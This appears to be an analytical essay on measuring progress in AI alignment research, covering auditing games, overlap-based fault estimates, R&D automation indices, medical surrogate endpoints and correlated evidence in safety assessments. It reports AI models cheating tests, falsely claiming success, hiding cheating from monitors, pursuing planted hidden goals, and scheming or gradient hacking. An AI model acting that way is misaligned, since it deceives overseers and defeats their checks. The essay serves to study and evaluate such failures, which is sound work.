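In *AuditBench*, success depended heavily on how the experimenters had planted the flaw. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest type of model, which had learned its behaviour from documents and received weaker training against confessing. It succeeded 22.2% of the time on models that had learned from conversations and received stronger training against confessing. Nobody knows which type a dangerous future model would resemble, if either, so Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on many types. They also warn that a flaw planted by narrow training on one behaviour may leave clearer traces inside a model than one that develops gradually.

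Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence so far that this matters in *Would this change your answer?*. They had an agent search ordinary conversations for strange behaviour that nobody had planted, then edit the prompts to find its cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of the function randomNum in 26 of 30 answers. After the agent renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only one of 30 answers.

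Another AI model then read the original conversation and predicted whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues gave this predictor three kinds of tool for reading the audited model's internal activity. All three had helped in auditing games, but none improved its predictions. The researchers' explanation is that a planted flaw often appears as an idea with no source in the conversation, such as a secret word the model avoids revealing. Natural behaviour usually does have a cause in the conversation. The tools detected both the cause and the behaviour, but almost never the connection between them.

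This means that a tool's success in auditing games may not carry over to models in use. It doesn't show that the tools would fail to find a real hidden goal, because a mistake about a function is an ordinary error, and predicting the effect of an edit is a different task from searching for an unknown flaw.

Planting a flaw can also make a model harder to audit. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) report in *How to train your model organism* that many models with planted flaws have become worse at ordinary conversation. The researchers retrained 80 such models with a less damaging method, then tried nine auditing tools. One tool, the logit lens, translates a model's intermediate activity into words. Using it to search for the hidden rule improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. So planted flaws may be easier or harder to find than natural ones, depending on the tool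 and how they were planted.

One alternative is to audit models whose flaws came to light after release. *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* (Marks, 2025) suggests testing whether an agent can discover the sycophancy of a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew. Such flaws arose naturally, but the known ones include only those that users noticed. A recent auditor's training data may also include accounts of the episode.

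### Estimating missed faults from overlap

Two reviewers who check the same material can estimate how many faults they both missed. Klazar (2025), in *Cardinalities in proofreading*, analyses a formula that the mathematician George Pólya suggested in 1975 for errors in a text. Suppose there are N errors, and two proofreaders find each one with probabilities p and q. They find about a = pN and b = qN errors. If they work independently, about c = pqN errors appear on both lists. Then

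ab/c = (pN × qN)/(pqN) = N

For example, one reviewer finds 60 faults, another finds 50, and 30 are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the faults the first one found, so its 50 faults are probably about half of all the faults, which puts the total at about 100. The two reviewers found 80 different faults between them, so about 20 remain undiscovered.

Now suppose there are still 100 faults and the reviewers again find 60 and 50, but both run on the same AI model and tend to find the same faults. If 45 faults are on both lists, the formula estimates a total of 60 × 50/45, or about 67 faults. The reviewers have found 65 different faults, so only about two seem to remain, when the true number is 35.

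The usual margin of error makes this worse. *What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) uses a corrected version of the formula that also gives a 95% interval. With 30 shared faults, the interval runs from about 84 to 115 and includes the true total. With 45, it runs from about 64 to 70 and excludes it. The interval allows for chance but not for shared blind spots, so it narrows as the reviewers become more alike, even though the estimate becomes less accurate.

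Two reviewers' findings can overlap too much even if the reviewers have nothing in common, because some faults are harder for everyone to find. Suppose there are 50 easy faults and 50 hard ones, and each reviewer finds 90% of the easy faults and 10% of the hard ones. Each reviewer finds 50 faults, and about 41 are on both lists. The formula then gives an estimated total of 61 faults (50 × 50 / 41) instead of 100.

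We can check the formula against a known total using an experiment in Song's *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026). Song had AI models review 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts that contained 150 planted errors. In one review each, Claude Opus 4.6 found 56 of the errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, including 35 that both found. From these counts, the formula gives a total of about 102 errors, which would leave 17 after the 85 that the two reviews found, but 65 actually remained.

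Two reviews by Claude give an even lower estimate. The most productive pair found 64 different errors. One review had found 56 and the other either 37 or 29, so the formula gives a total of 71 or 77, about half the real total. These figures are rough because a program matched findings to planted errors and Song did not check its results by hand.

A second AI reviewer from another developer should help, but its errors won't be independent of the first's. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models from the same developer make especially similar mistakes, and so do the more accurate models. Adding a human reviewer may help more. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), language models named mostly the same limitations of research papers, whereas human experts tended to name different ones. Human experts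 can also miss errors that AI systems catch. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) describes a benchmark whose official solution silently dropped two samples, an error that all five AI auditors noticed and the human experts missed.

The formula can also overestimate the number of faults when reviewers look for different things. If one concentrates on code and finds 60 faults, and the other concentrates on the written argument and finds 50, they may have only 20 in common, and the formula gives 150. With similar AI reviewers, the formula is likely to underestimate instead. A large estimate from such a pair is therefore a good reason to keep looking, but a small one is weak evidence that they have found nearly everything.

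### The dispute over a score for auditing

Marks, who works at Anthropic, argues that researchers should build tools that increase an AI agent's success rate on a standard set of auditing games. People who design model architectures already have a similar measure, which is how well a model predicts text for a given amount of computing. Alignment researchers have no such measure, he argues, so they struggle to tell which approaches are working and rely on the opinions of a few prominent people. With repeatable games, they could find out during a project whether a tool helps. Marks admits that the games of 2025 were not yet good enough for this and that they would have to change as AI systems change.

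Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, objected in the comments that "numbers-go-up science" is an oxymoron. He argued that great science produces new concepts that nobody can score against the old ones. If physicists after Galileo had chosen a number to raise, they would have missed most of the later progress, because they couldn't have known which number mattered. Ngo wants junior researchers to try to understand misalignment better than anyone else, and he fears they will spend their time improving somebody's proxy. He thinks a bad metric is worse than none because it misleads people.

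Marks replied that solving a problem nobody else can solve is a good way to prove an insight is real, as physicists did in 1945 with the atomic bomb. He agreed that bad metrics are worse than none, but said that he was proposing one particular metric and that Ngo had given no reason to think it was a bad one.

That seems a fair answer to Ngo's general argument. Karvonen and colleagues have since found a more specific reason for doubt, because tools that raised the score in auditing games did not help with natural behaviour. Marks, who worked on that study, had already warned in 2025 of techniques that work only on planted flaws. The result also partly supports measurement, since it took a second measured comparison to expose the weakness of the first.

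Fabien Roger, also of Anthropic, accepted the general idea but doubted that small gains in the score mean much. He expects a technique to find a given flaw almost always or almost never, so he cares more about building difficult games than about moving an agent from 50% to 60%. Some of the later results in *AuditBench* fit this view. On one model with a hidden bias against AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs without extra tools and 15 of 16 with the best ones, a jump that an average over 14 behaviours hides.

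Greenblatt worried mainly that the games would differ too much from the cases he fears most. Current models are bad at keeping secrets, so an auditor can often expose their secrets just by talking to them, but he doesn't expect that to work on the most dangerous systems. No tool raised the success rate by more than about two percentage points on the *AuditBench* models that were hardest to audit.

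Harder games are also slow to build. Marks estimated that the model for Anthropic's original game took 8 to 12 months of full-time work by one person, and that he could make another of similar quality in 1.5 to 3 months. At that pace, automated researchers could easily overfit to one game before people finished the next.

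## Counts of work done and checks against later outcomes

AI companies publish figures on how much of their own work their models do. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged by May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The figure is the share of lines in production code that Anthropic's records attribute to Claude. The records have gaps, and ordinary programs generated some of the other lines, so people probably wrote only part of the rest.

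A share of lines shows who wrote the code but not what the code achieved. Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though it says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. It does report an outcome for more than 800 fixes that Claude made in April 2026, which reduced one class of errors in Anthropic's service by a factor of a thousand. A company can log such errors as they happen, but it has no similar log of the times a released model misleads someone without anyone noticing.

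### The work that Claude "leads"

In September 2026 Anthropic published a broader count, the R&D Automation Index, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The index uses a scale, developed by the research organisation Epoch AI, that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that AI "collaborates" at AL3, doing large parts of a task under close human direction, and "leads" at AL4, completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

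Anthropic used its own models to rate its research and development from internal records such as Slack messages. In August, 26% of the work was at AL4, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) also concludes from early evidence that AI can't yet automate the whole process.

The share of tasks above a threshold can jump even when the underlying change is small. Suppose that 25 out of 100 tasks need slightly more human direction than AL4 allows. A slightly better model would move all 25 across the threshold, and so would a slightly more lenient rater. The rise from under 1% to 26% probably reflects a real change in how people at Anthropic work, but it doesn't show how much more useful Claude became. The index also doesn't measure quality, so an agent that designs and runs a flawed experiment from a one-line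 instruction still counts as having led the work.

Neither of these figures separates safety research from work on capabilities, and no laboratory appears to have published a similar count for safety research alone. The closest figure is for computing power. In one week of July, about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety work, and the share was about 12% for research that AI itself was driving. These shares roughly measure the effort put into safety research, not its results. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, Anthropic cautions that safety research can take a lot of time without needing as much computing power as training a large model.

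### Self-reports and measured progress

When Anthropic published the index, the public evidence didn't show a sustained doubling in the company's pace of progress. The documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, released that month, estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported on an 11-week investigation with access to the company's internal data. It found that since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before on an index of benchmark scores (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

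Anthropic's staff reported much larger gains. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls, staff using the company's best internal model estimated they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR considers these answers very weak evidence. Staff put little effort into them, and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

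People can be wrong about whether AI helps them at all. In a 2025 trial, METR randomly chose the tasks on which 16 experienced programmers could use AI (described in IBM's *Does AI Really Make Coding Faster?*, in Japanese). The programmers took 19% longer on those tasks, but afterwards believed that AI had made them 20% faster. The tools are now far better, so the slowdown is weak evidence about current work, but the gap between belief and measurement is still a reason to distrust surveys. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) gave little weight to a staff survey for this reason, and because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions.

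A large speedup in one part of a job can produce a much smaller speedup overall. If writing code takes up half of a project and AI makes it eight times faster, the project takes 1/2 + 1/16 of the original time, so it goes only about 1.8 times faster. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, the parts that haven't been sped up limit the speedup of the whole. Anthropic has seen this happen, with human review of code becoming a new bottleneck.

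The 1.9 figure is itself a proxy. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) relays METR's caution that the index may overstate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check. Readers also can't fully check METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that publishing the details could give others "a road map" for going faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement. The investigation also concerned capabilities and gives no estimate of how much faster safety research has become.

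### Activity and results in software

Software developers at many companies show the same gap between activity and results. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), whose findings MIT Sloan summarised in September, estimate that AI tools raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match. At the highest estimate, developers did more than twice as much coding per release as before.

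Some of the extra code may have made each release better, which a count of releases would not show. Downloads are also an imperfect measure of value, since users have limited time to try new programs. But a developer still has to test and review the code and decide what is worth releasing, so faster coding can lengthen the queue for those steps.

Safety research has similar steps. Experiments, training methods and draft papers correspond to coding activity. A finding that others have confirmed, or a method that a company adopts for its production models, corresponds roughly to a release. The outcome, which is whether the method reduces harm to users, comes later still. Agents can produce more drafts very cheaply, but the $9 papers in the experiment by Zhang, Wang and colleagues all fell short of a leading conference's standard.

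The 180% and 30% figures shouldn't be applied to research, where the bottlenecks may be larger or smaller than in software. Researchers can have to wait for computing power as well as for someone to read their results, and a negative result may be valuable even if nobody adopts anything because of it. But in research too, a rise in activity gives no reliable estimate of the rise in results. Software developers can count releases and downloads within weeks, while safety researchers may wait years for equivalent measures or never get them.

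### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers also have to judge treatments before the outcome is known. A trial that measures deaths can take years, so researchers often use a *surrogate endpoint*, a measure that changes sooner, such as blood pressure or tumour size. They have learned from serious mistakes that relying on a surrogate can lead them to misjudge a treatment, even when the surrogate predicts the outcome well.

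The best-known example is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). After a heart attack, patients who often have a certain kind of irregular heartbeat are more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress those heartbeats, so many doctors expected them to save lives. Researchers first tested the drugs on each patient, then randomly assigned those whose irregular heartbeats were suppressed to keep taking the drug or to take a placebo.

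*Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt et al., 1991) reports that after an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%). Every patient had done well on the surrogate, yet the drugs more than doubled the death rate, probably because they could also trigger fatal heart rhythms.

Without a placebo group, doctors might never have noticed that the drugs were causing deaths. Patients with damaged hearts often die suddenly, so each death on the drugs would have looked like a result of the disease. If a safety method made a released model slightly worse, the harm would be similarly hard to notice, because people already expect such models to fail sometimes.

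The statistician Ross Prentice had set out what a surrogate must do in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (1989). By his definition, a test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the outcome. He gave four criteria for checking this, which translate fairly directly to AI:

| Criterion | In CAST | For a safety benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| The treatment changes the surrogate | Met: the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats | The training method raises the benchmark score |
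| The treatment changes the outcome | Met, but in the wrong direction | The method changes the rate of incidents among users |
| The surrogate predicts the outcome | Met: patients with more irregular heartbeats died more often | Models with better scores cause fewer incidents |
| The surrogate captures the treatment's whole effect on the outcome | Not met: the drugs caused deaths by another route | Models with the same score cause equally many incidents, whether or not developers used the method |

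The last criterion is the most demanding. If Z is the treatment, S the surrogate and T the outcome, it requires that

P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

In words, once someone knows the surrogate, knowing the treatment doesn't improve their prediction of the outcome. Suppose ordinary models that score 80% on a deception benchmark mislead users in 10 out of every million conversations. A model that reaches 80% through a new training method should also mislead users in about 10 per million. If it misleads them in 30, the method has raised the score partly in ways that don't help users.

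### What the criteria demand of a benchmark

Chen and colleagues' experiments on alignment failures meet the first criterion, because their agents' methods raised the scores. The experiments don't test the other criteria, because nobody released the repaired models to users. The comparison with the Petri audit is a partial substitute, but an audit is also a proxy, so agreement between the scores and the audit doesn't establish whether either predicts incidents.

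The last criterion is hard to establish even with data from real users, because it requires that two groups don't differ, and a study can only show that any difference is probably smaller than some amount. The result also applies only to the kind of treatment studied. Evidence that a benchmark predicts incidents after developers retrain a model on honest answers wouldn't show that it also predicts them after developers adjust the model's internal activity.

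Medical statisticians later developed a more practical test. *The Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Meta-Analyses of Randomized Experiments* (Buyse et al., 2000) combines many trials to test whether treatments with a larger effect on the surrogate also have a larger effect on the outcome. For AI, each trial would be a company's test of a training method on real users. A company that released ten models a year, each with many changes, would learn very little this way from its ordinary releases.

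A proxy may also be good enough for one purpose and useless for another. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents 240 real freelance projects, and people at the Center for AI Safety judge whether a client would accept the work. The organisers tried using an AI judge instead. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the AI judge put the new models in the right order but rated Claude Opus 4.8 about two and a half times too high and GPT-5.5 almost three times too high. People had accepted 8.3% and 6.3% of their work, respectively, so the AI judge would have put both at around 20%.

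The AI judge was good enough for choosing between the two models, but it would have badly misled anyone deciding whether either was ready to replace a freelancer. Safety benchmarks are also used for both kinds of decision. A benchmark that ranks two training methods correctly is enough to pick the better one, but deciding whether to release a model requires some idea of how often it will fail.

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) argue that benchmarks in general are likely to have errors of this kind, because test designers often pick tasks that are easy to grade and developers sometimes train models to do well on the test. Epoch therefore tried AI models on work that its staff do regularly, such as planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards it applies to people. The best models scored 65% on average.

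### Checks against later events

Several kinds of check can bring evidence about outcomes into the evaluation of safety research, although none covers the outcomes that matter most:

| Check | Delay | What else could explain the result | What it cannot reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions registered before release | Weeks to months after release | New safeguards; different users; a loose definition of an incident | Failures nobody thought to predict |
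| Incident rates | Weeks for common failures, years for rare ones | Better or worse detection; a change in the tasks people give the model | Harm that nobody detects |
| Transfer to a production model | The time for a training run and its tests | Other training that adds to the effect or cancels it | Behaviour in real use, unless the company releases the model |
| Completed research from after the knowledge cutoff | Almost none | Leaked answers; a selection of unusually clear results | Whether the research makes later systems safer |

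Before releasing a model, its developers could register a prediction with an outside organisation, for example that agents will falsely claim to have finished a task in 5 to 20 out of every 10,000 sessions over the next three months. They would also define a false claim and say who will count them. If they make many such predictions and give each range a probability of 80%, about 80% of the ranges should contain the true figure. A lower share would mean that their tests had made them overconfident.

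A written forecast also stops people from deciding afterwards that they had expected the result. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. METR's later estimate was well above that range, though its uncertainty was large. Greenblatt's forecast was useful because it was specific enough to turn out wrong, whereas almost any result would have been consistent with a prediction that progress would "continue to accelerate".

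Checking predictions about disasters against outcomes is much less informative. Suppose a model is equally likely to be safe or to have a 10% chance of causing a disaster each year. A year without a disaster lowers the probability that the model is dangerous only from 50% to about 47%. Developers can score well on hundreds of forecasts about minor failures and still have no track record of forecasting disasters, which worry them most.

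Incident counts are hard to interpret without the number of uses that produced them. Anthropic has published some figures with denominators for its internal agents. In August 2026, its online monitor checked more than a billion agent decisions before they took effect and blocked about one in 47,000, or over 21,000 that month. A separate system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of these reached a human reader.

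These figures are useful, but they don't give the monitors' precision or recall, and they can change whenever a monitor changes. If Anthropic improved its monitor to catch 80% of bad decisions instead of 50%, the blocked rate for bad decisions would rise by 60% even though the agents behaved no differently.

An incident rate also depends on the unit used. If agents start taking twice as many steps per task but still do one harmful thing per thousand tasks, the rate per step halves, while the rate per task, which is closer to what a user experiences, stays the same. People may also give a model harder work as they learn to trust it, so its incident rate could rise even as the model improves. A comparison of two models is most reliable when both do the same mix of tasks over the same period under the same monitor.

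Evaluators can also test a tool on past incidents. Anthropic examined the bugs behind earlier failures of its claude.ai website and estimated that an automated review of every code change would have caught about a third of them before release. This is better evidence than a count of the tool's comments, because each bug had caused a real failure. But the estimate covers only bugs that people eventually traced, and it doesn't measure how many false alarms programmers would have had to read.

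Testing a method on the model a company plans to release removes much of the doubt about whether a result on small models will carry over. In one such test, the method from the weak-to-strong experiment produced no clear gain on Claude Sonnet 4. Production models go through many stages of training, however, and a later stage may undo an improvement or produce the same improvement without the method. A fair test needs two versions that went through the same stages, one with the method and one without it. Few outsiders can run such a test, and its result is usually another benchmark score.

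An evaluator can test an agent on a study completed after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data ends, so that the model could not have learned the results in training. The evaluator removes the results, and the agent predicts what the study found or chooses which experiment to run next. Because the results already exist, the evaluator doesn't have to wait for them to check the agent's answer.

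Anthropic found 129 moments in its own research sessions when a researcher working with Claude had followed an unhelpful direction. It showed other Claude models only the work up to that point and had them propose the next step. Another Claude model, which was given the session's outcome, compared each proposal with what the researcher had done. It rated Opus 4.5's proposal better 51% of the time, and the newer Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

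Anthropic had picked these moments because the researcher's choice left room for improvement, which favoured the models. In another 127 moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions beat the researcher's choice only about 20% of the time. If the two kinds of moment were equally common, a model with scores of 64% and 20% would beat the researcher about 42% of the time. The improvement between models is more informative than either score, though both the models and the judge were versions of Claude.

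Tests on published studies are also skewed because researchers are more likely to publish experiments that worked. If 70% of the studies in a test had positive results, an agent that always predicted success would be right 70% of the time. Evaluators need to compare agents with that baseline and block web searches that could reveal the results. They also need to keep adding new studies, because each new model has a later training cutoff. Even a perfect score would show only that an agent can predict what researchers find, not that it knows which findings will make later systems safer.

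In most sciences, repeated checks against reality eventually correct mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research cannot safely rely on this, because an over-optimistic assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous model before anyone catches the error. This is a strong objection to waiting for outcomes as the main safeguard, but a weaker one to using minor, recoverable failures to learn which benchmarks to trust.

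### A study of benchmark gains and incidents

A single company could test whether a gain on a benchmark predicts fewer incidents. It should choose a failure that is common, fairly harmless and possible to confirm from records. A good candidate is an agent's false claim to have run a test. Reviewers could check the claim against the agent's logs, so a training method that only taught the agent to sound more convincing would not appear to work.

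The company would take 12 training methods from an automated researcher's search, including the best and some from the middle and bottom of the ranking. It would apply each to a copy of the same production model and keep a thirteenth copy unchanged. It would then measure every copy again on new benchmark questions, because chance variation in the original scores would make the link between scores and incidents look weaker than it is.

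The 12 methods should include pairs with about the same benchmark score but different kinds of training. For instance, one method might train the model on examples of honest reports, and the other might adjust its internal activity. If one method in a pair caused clearly more incidents than the other, the benchmark would fail Prentice's last criterion.

Next, the company would check that each of the 13 copies met its usual standards for release, then assign customers to the copies at random. Reviewers would confirm incidents without knowing which copy had produced them, and would also read a random sample of sessions that no monitor had flagged. Before the trial began, the company would register its predictions and a rule for withdrawing any copy that did noticeably worse than the unchanged model. The organisers of CAST stopped giving patients encainide and flecainide early because patients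 on those drugs were doing worse than patients on placebo.

The trial would have to be large. Suppose the unchanged model makes a false claim in one session out of 1,000, and a method reduces that rate by a fifth. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the company would need about 350,000 sessions for each copy, or about 4.6 million for all 13. It would then expect about 350 sessions with a false claim from the unchanged model and 280 from the improved one.

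Sessions from the same customer tend to be similar, which raises the number needed further. If each customer contributed 20 sessions with a correlation of 0.05 between them, the total would roughly double to about nine million sessions. A large AI company could collect that many quickly, unlike an academic group.

The main analysis would compare each method's benchmark gain with its reduction in incidents. With only 12 methods, the correlation would have to be about 0.58 or higher to be distinguishable from chance. A strong correlation would support using the benchmark for this failure on models with similar ability and training. If the middle-ranked methods prevented as many incidents as the best ones, developers would have good reason to stop their searches earlier.

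The same study design would not work for the most serious failures. A failure that occurred in one session out of 100,000 would require about 35 million sessions for each copy, and more after allowing for similar sessions from the same customer. If the failure were dangerous, the company could not responsibly let it happen hundreds of times to count it.

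## Combining many results into a judgement of safety

When a model's failures would be too dangerous to count after release, someone has to judge its risk beforehand from indirect evidence. Bowkis and colleagues call this judgement an *overall safety assessment*, whether it is a formal argument, a risk report or one person's opinion. They are mainly concerned with how likely the next AI agent is to be *scheming*, which they define as covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden goal. Occasionally cheating on a test doesn't meet this definition.

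A good assessment has to be *calibrated*, meaning that about one in a hundred of the agents given a 1% chance of scheming turn out to be scheming. This is hard to check, because a company releases few agents and may never learn which of them were scheming.

Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan in which each generation of agents helps to assess the next. Once people are confident that Agent 0 isn't scheming, it does much of the research on Agent 1. If the resulting assessment is good enough, the company deploys Agent 1, which then helps to assess Agent 2. Each assessment must also cover whether people will be able to judge the new agent's research. The risk of a mistake can add up over the generations. If every assessment had an independent 2% chance of wrongly clearing a scheming agent, the chance of at least one such mistake in ten generations would be about 18%.

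The plan could fail because Agent 0 was scheming after all and sabotaged the research, or because nobody finds a way to align the next agent, though people would at least know about the second failure. Bowkis and colleagues set both possibilities aside and argue that agents with no hidden goals could still produce a convincing assessment that is badly wrong.

### The argument from undetected errors

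The argument's first claim is that an overall safety assessment requires judgements that are hard to supervise. Someone has to decide what an honesty test on today's model implies about its successor, how to combine results that may share a flaw, and which research is worth doing. At first, people would make most of these judgements while agents ran the experiments. Later, agents would invent metrics and write the assessments, and people would act more like a funding body that reads reports from the researchers it pays.

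There is decent evidence that combining many results into a judgement of safety is difficult. In Chen and colleagues' experiment on alignment failures, a repaired model looked mostly honest on benchmarks but fairly deceptive in an audit. The evidence that people get these judgements systematically wrong is less direct. Bowkis and colleagues rely on the history of science and on fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are hard to verify and errors can last a long time. They accept that research done entirely by people has the same weakness.

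Bowkis and colleagues next claim that the errors left after review are mostly of the kind that reviewers miss, which is almost true by definition. They add that training makes the problem worse, because developers reward agents for work that people approve of, including work that only looks correct.

Suppose an agent's research contains 80 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 95% of the obvious errors and 20% of the subtle ones. They catch 80 errors in all and miss 20. Developers then train the agent until it makes only eight obvious errors, but it still makes 20 subtle ones. Reviewers now catch about 12 errors and miss about 16. The number they catch has fallen by 85%, which looks like progress, but the number they miss has fallen by less than 20%.

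The experiment by Baker and colleagues, in which a model learned to hide its cheating, shows that training can have this kind of effect. Bowkis and colleagues also cite figures that developers published on impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success 29% of the time. So agents often produce misleading work when they can't do a task honestly. The figures don't show that reviewers would miss such work, because the testers knew the tasks were impossible and so knew any claim of success was false. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many errors by current models are fairly easy to catch.

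Agents may also make errors that human reviewers don't expect. For example, models can sometimes tell who wrote a text from subtle clues, so a model under test might recognise an agent-written scenario from details that no human reviewer would think to check. The claim is plausible, but Bowkis and colleagues support it with examples and don't estimate how often such errors happen.

The concern about the volume of AI-written research is less speculative, since agents can already write papers very cheaply. More papers will contain more errors in total, and reviewers who have to read them quickly will probably miss a larger share. Bowkis and colleagues cite a review of research on *automation bias*, people's tendency to rely too much on automated advice.

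They also argue, without measuring it, that agents' errors will be more correlated than people's. Copies of one model share their weights and training data, and agents trained against the same reward model pick up its biases. Other studies support part of this argument. AI judges of conference papers agreed with each other much more than with human reviewers, and models from the same developer make especially similar mistakes. But human researchers also learn from the same papers and colleagues, and those studies didn't compare people with agents on alignment research.

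In the weak-to-strong experiment, people devised the score, PGR, and agents only tried to raise it. Once agents invent metrics themselves, a single flaw could spread further, because every later study that tried to raise a score with a hidden flaw would inherit that flaw. Bowkis and colleagues go further and suggest that alignment may eventually depend on arguments that no human can follow, though this is conjecture about systems that don't exist yet.

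The remaining premise is that people may not discover a wrong verdict in time. Bowkis and colleagues cite *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026), a note in which their colleague Charlie Griffin argues that the most direct feedback is often the most dangerous. A drug trial in patients is more informative than an experiment in a dish, but a patient may die. Developers who train an AI system to make money can start with an imaginary trading account, move to a real one and then let the system run a company, and they can learn from its losses at each stage. But alignment researchers can't release a misaligned superintelligence (an AI system far more capable than people) and adjust its training after it causes a catastrophe.

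The premise is hard to dispute in that extreme case. For the next few models, whether it holds depends on how much each one differs from the last. A reader of Griffin's note replies that progress has been fast but continuous, with smaller steps as companies release models more often. Small steps help with problems that grow gradually, such as a rising rate of false claims, because people can notice these problems early. They help less if an agent behaves well until it is capable enough to gain something by misbehaving. Frequent releases also leave less time to study each model.

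### Ten favourable papers

To illustrate correlated evidence, Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest the next agent isn't scheming. They give no numbers, so suppose each paper has a 90% chance of a favourable result if the agent is safe and a 30% chance if it isn't. A favourable result is then three times as likely if the agent is safe. If assessors start from even odds and treat the papers as independent, ten favourable results make the odds 3^10 to 1, or 59,049 to 1, that the agent is safe, which leaves about a 0.002% chance that it is unsafe.

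Now suppose that all ten papers rely on one assumption, such as a particular theory of how AI agents behave, and that this assumption has a 10% chance of being false. If it is false, each paper has a 90% chance of a favourable result whether or not the agent is safe. The chances of ten favourable results are then:

Safe agent: 0.9^10 ≈ 0.349

Unsafe agent: 0.9 × 0.3^10 + 0.1 × 0.9^10 ≈ 0.035

The evidence now favours safety by only ten to one, so the chance that the agent is unsafe is about 9%. That is more than 5,000 times the first figure, although no paper reported anything incorrectly. More papers of the same kind would hardly change it:

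| Favourable papers | Chance that the agent is unsafe, if the papers are independent | Chance that it is unsafe, with the shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 29% |
| 3 | 3.6% | 12% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 9.4% |
| 10 | 0.002% | 9.1% |
| 100 | Practically zero | 9.1% |

The ten favourable results raise the chance that the assumption is false, from 10% to about 18%. This is because unsafe agents get ten favourable results as often as safe ones if the assumption is false, but almost never if it is true.

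Research that tests the assumption, or avoids it, is much more useful than another paper that relies on it. If researchers reduced the chance that the assumption is false from 10% to 1%, the risk would fall from 9% to about 1%. Adding one paper of the same strength that didn't rely on the assumption would instead reduce the risk from 9% to about 3%. If five of the original papers had relied on this assumption and the other five on an unrelated one that also had a 10% chance of being false, the risk would have been about 1% from the start.

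The 9% figure holds only if flawed papers look as favourable as sound ones. If a false assumption instead made every result a coin toss, ten favourable results in a row would be rare, and seeing them would leave only about a 0.03% chance that the agent is unsafe. So correlation is most worrying when the shared error also makes the results look good. Training agents to please reviewers could produce such errors.

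Real dependencies can be harder to spot than one shared assumption. Suppose three papers each have an even chance of being wrong, the first two are independent, and the third is wrong exactly when the first two are both right or both wrong. Any two of the papers are independent, but all three are wrong a quarter of the time, compared with an eighth if all three were independent of one another. Dependencies can also appear suddenly. If the next agent learns *gradient hacking*, influencing its own training to protect its goals, every paper that assumed it couldn't do so becomes unreliable at once.

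Assessors could try to simplify the problem by having an agent choose a few key papers. Bowkis and colleagues point out that people would then have to trust the agent's choice. For example, even if the model under assessment were unsafe, a set of 30 independent papers would contain at least ten favourable ones about 41% of the time, and the agent could choose ten of those.

Engineers who write *safety cases*, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, face a similar problem. Bowkis and colleagues mention a proposal to map the dependencies with a Bayesian belief network, a diagram that links each claim to the claims it depends on and assigns probabilities to them. For the ten papers, adding one entry for the shared assumption would be enough to produce the 9%, but someone would have to think of that assumption first.

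### Learning from easier tasks

If iteration can't correct these errors in time, agents have to get hard-to-supervise judgements right the first time. Ordinary human feedback can't teach them to do this, because it contains the same errors. Bowkis and colleagues discuss one remedy, *generalisation*, in which developers would train an agent on related tasks that people can mark reliably and hope that the skill transfers.

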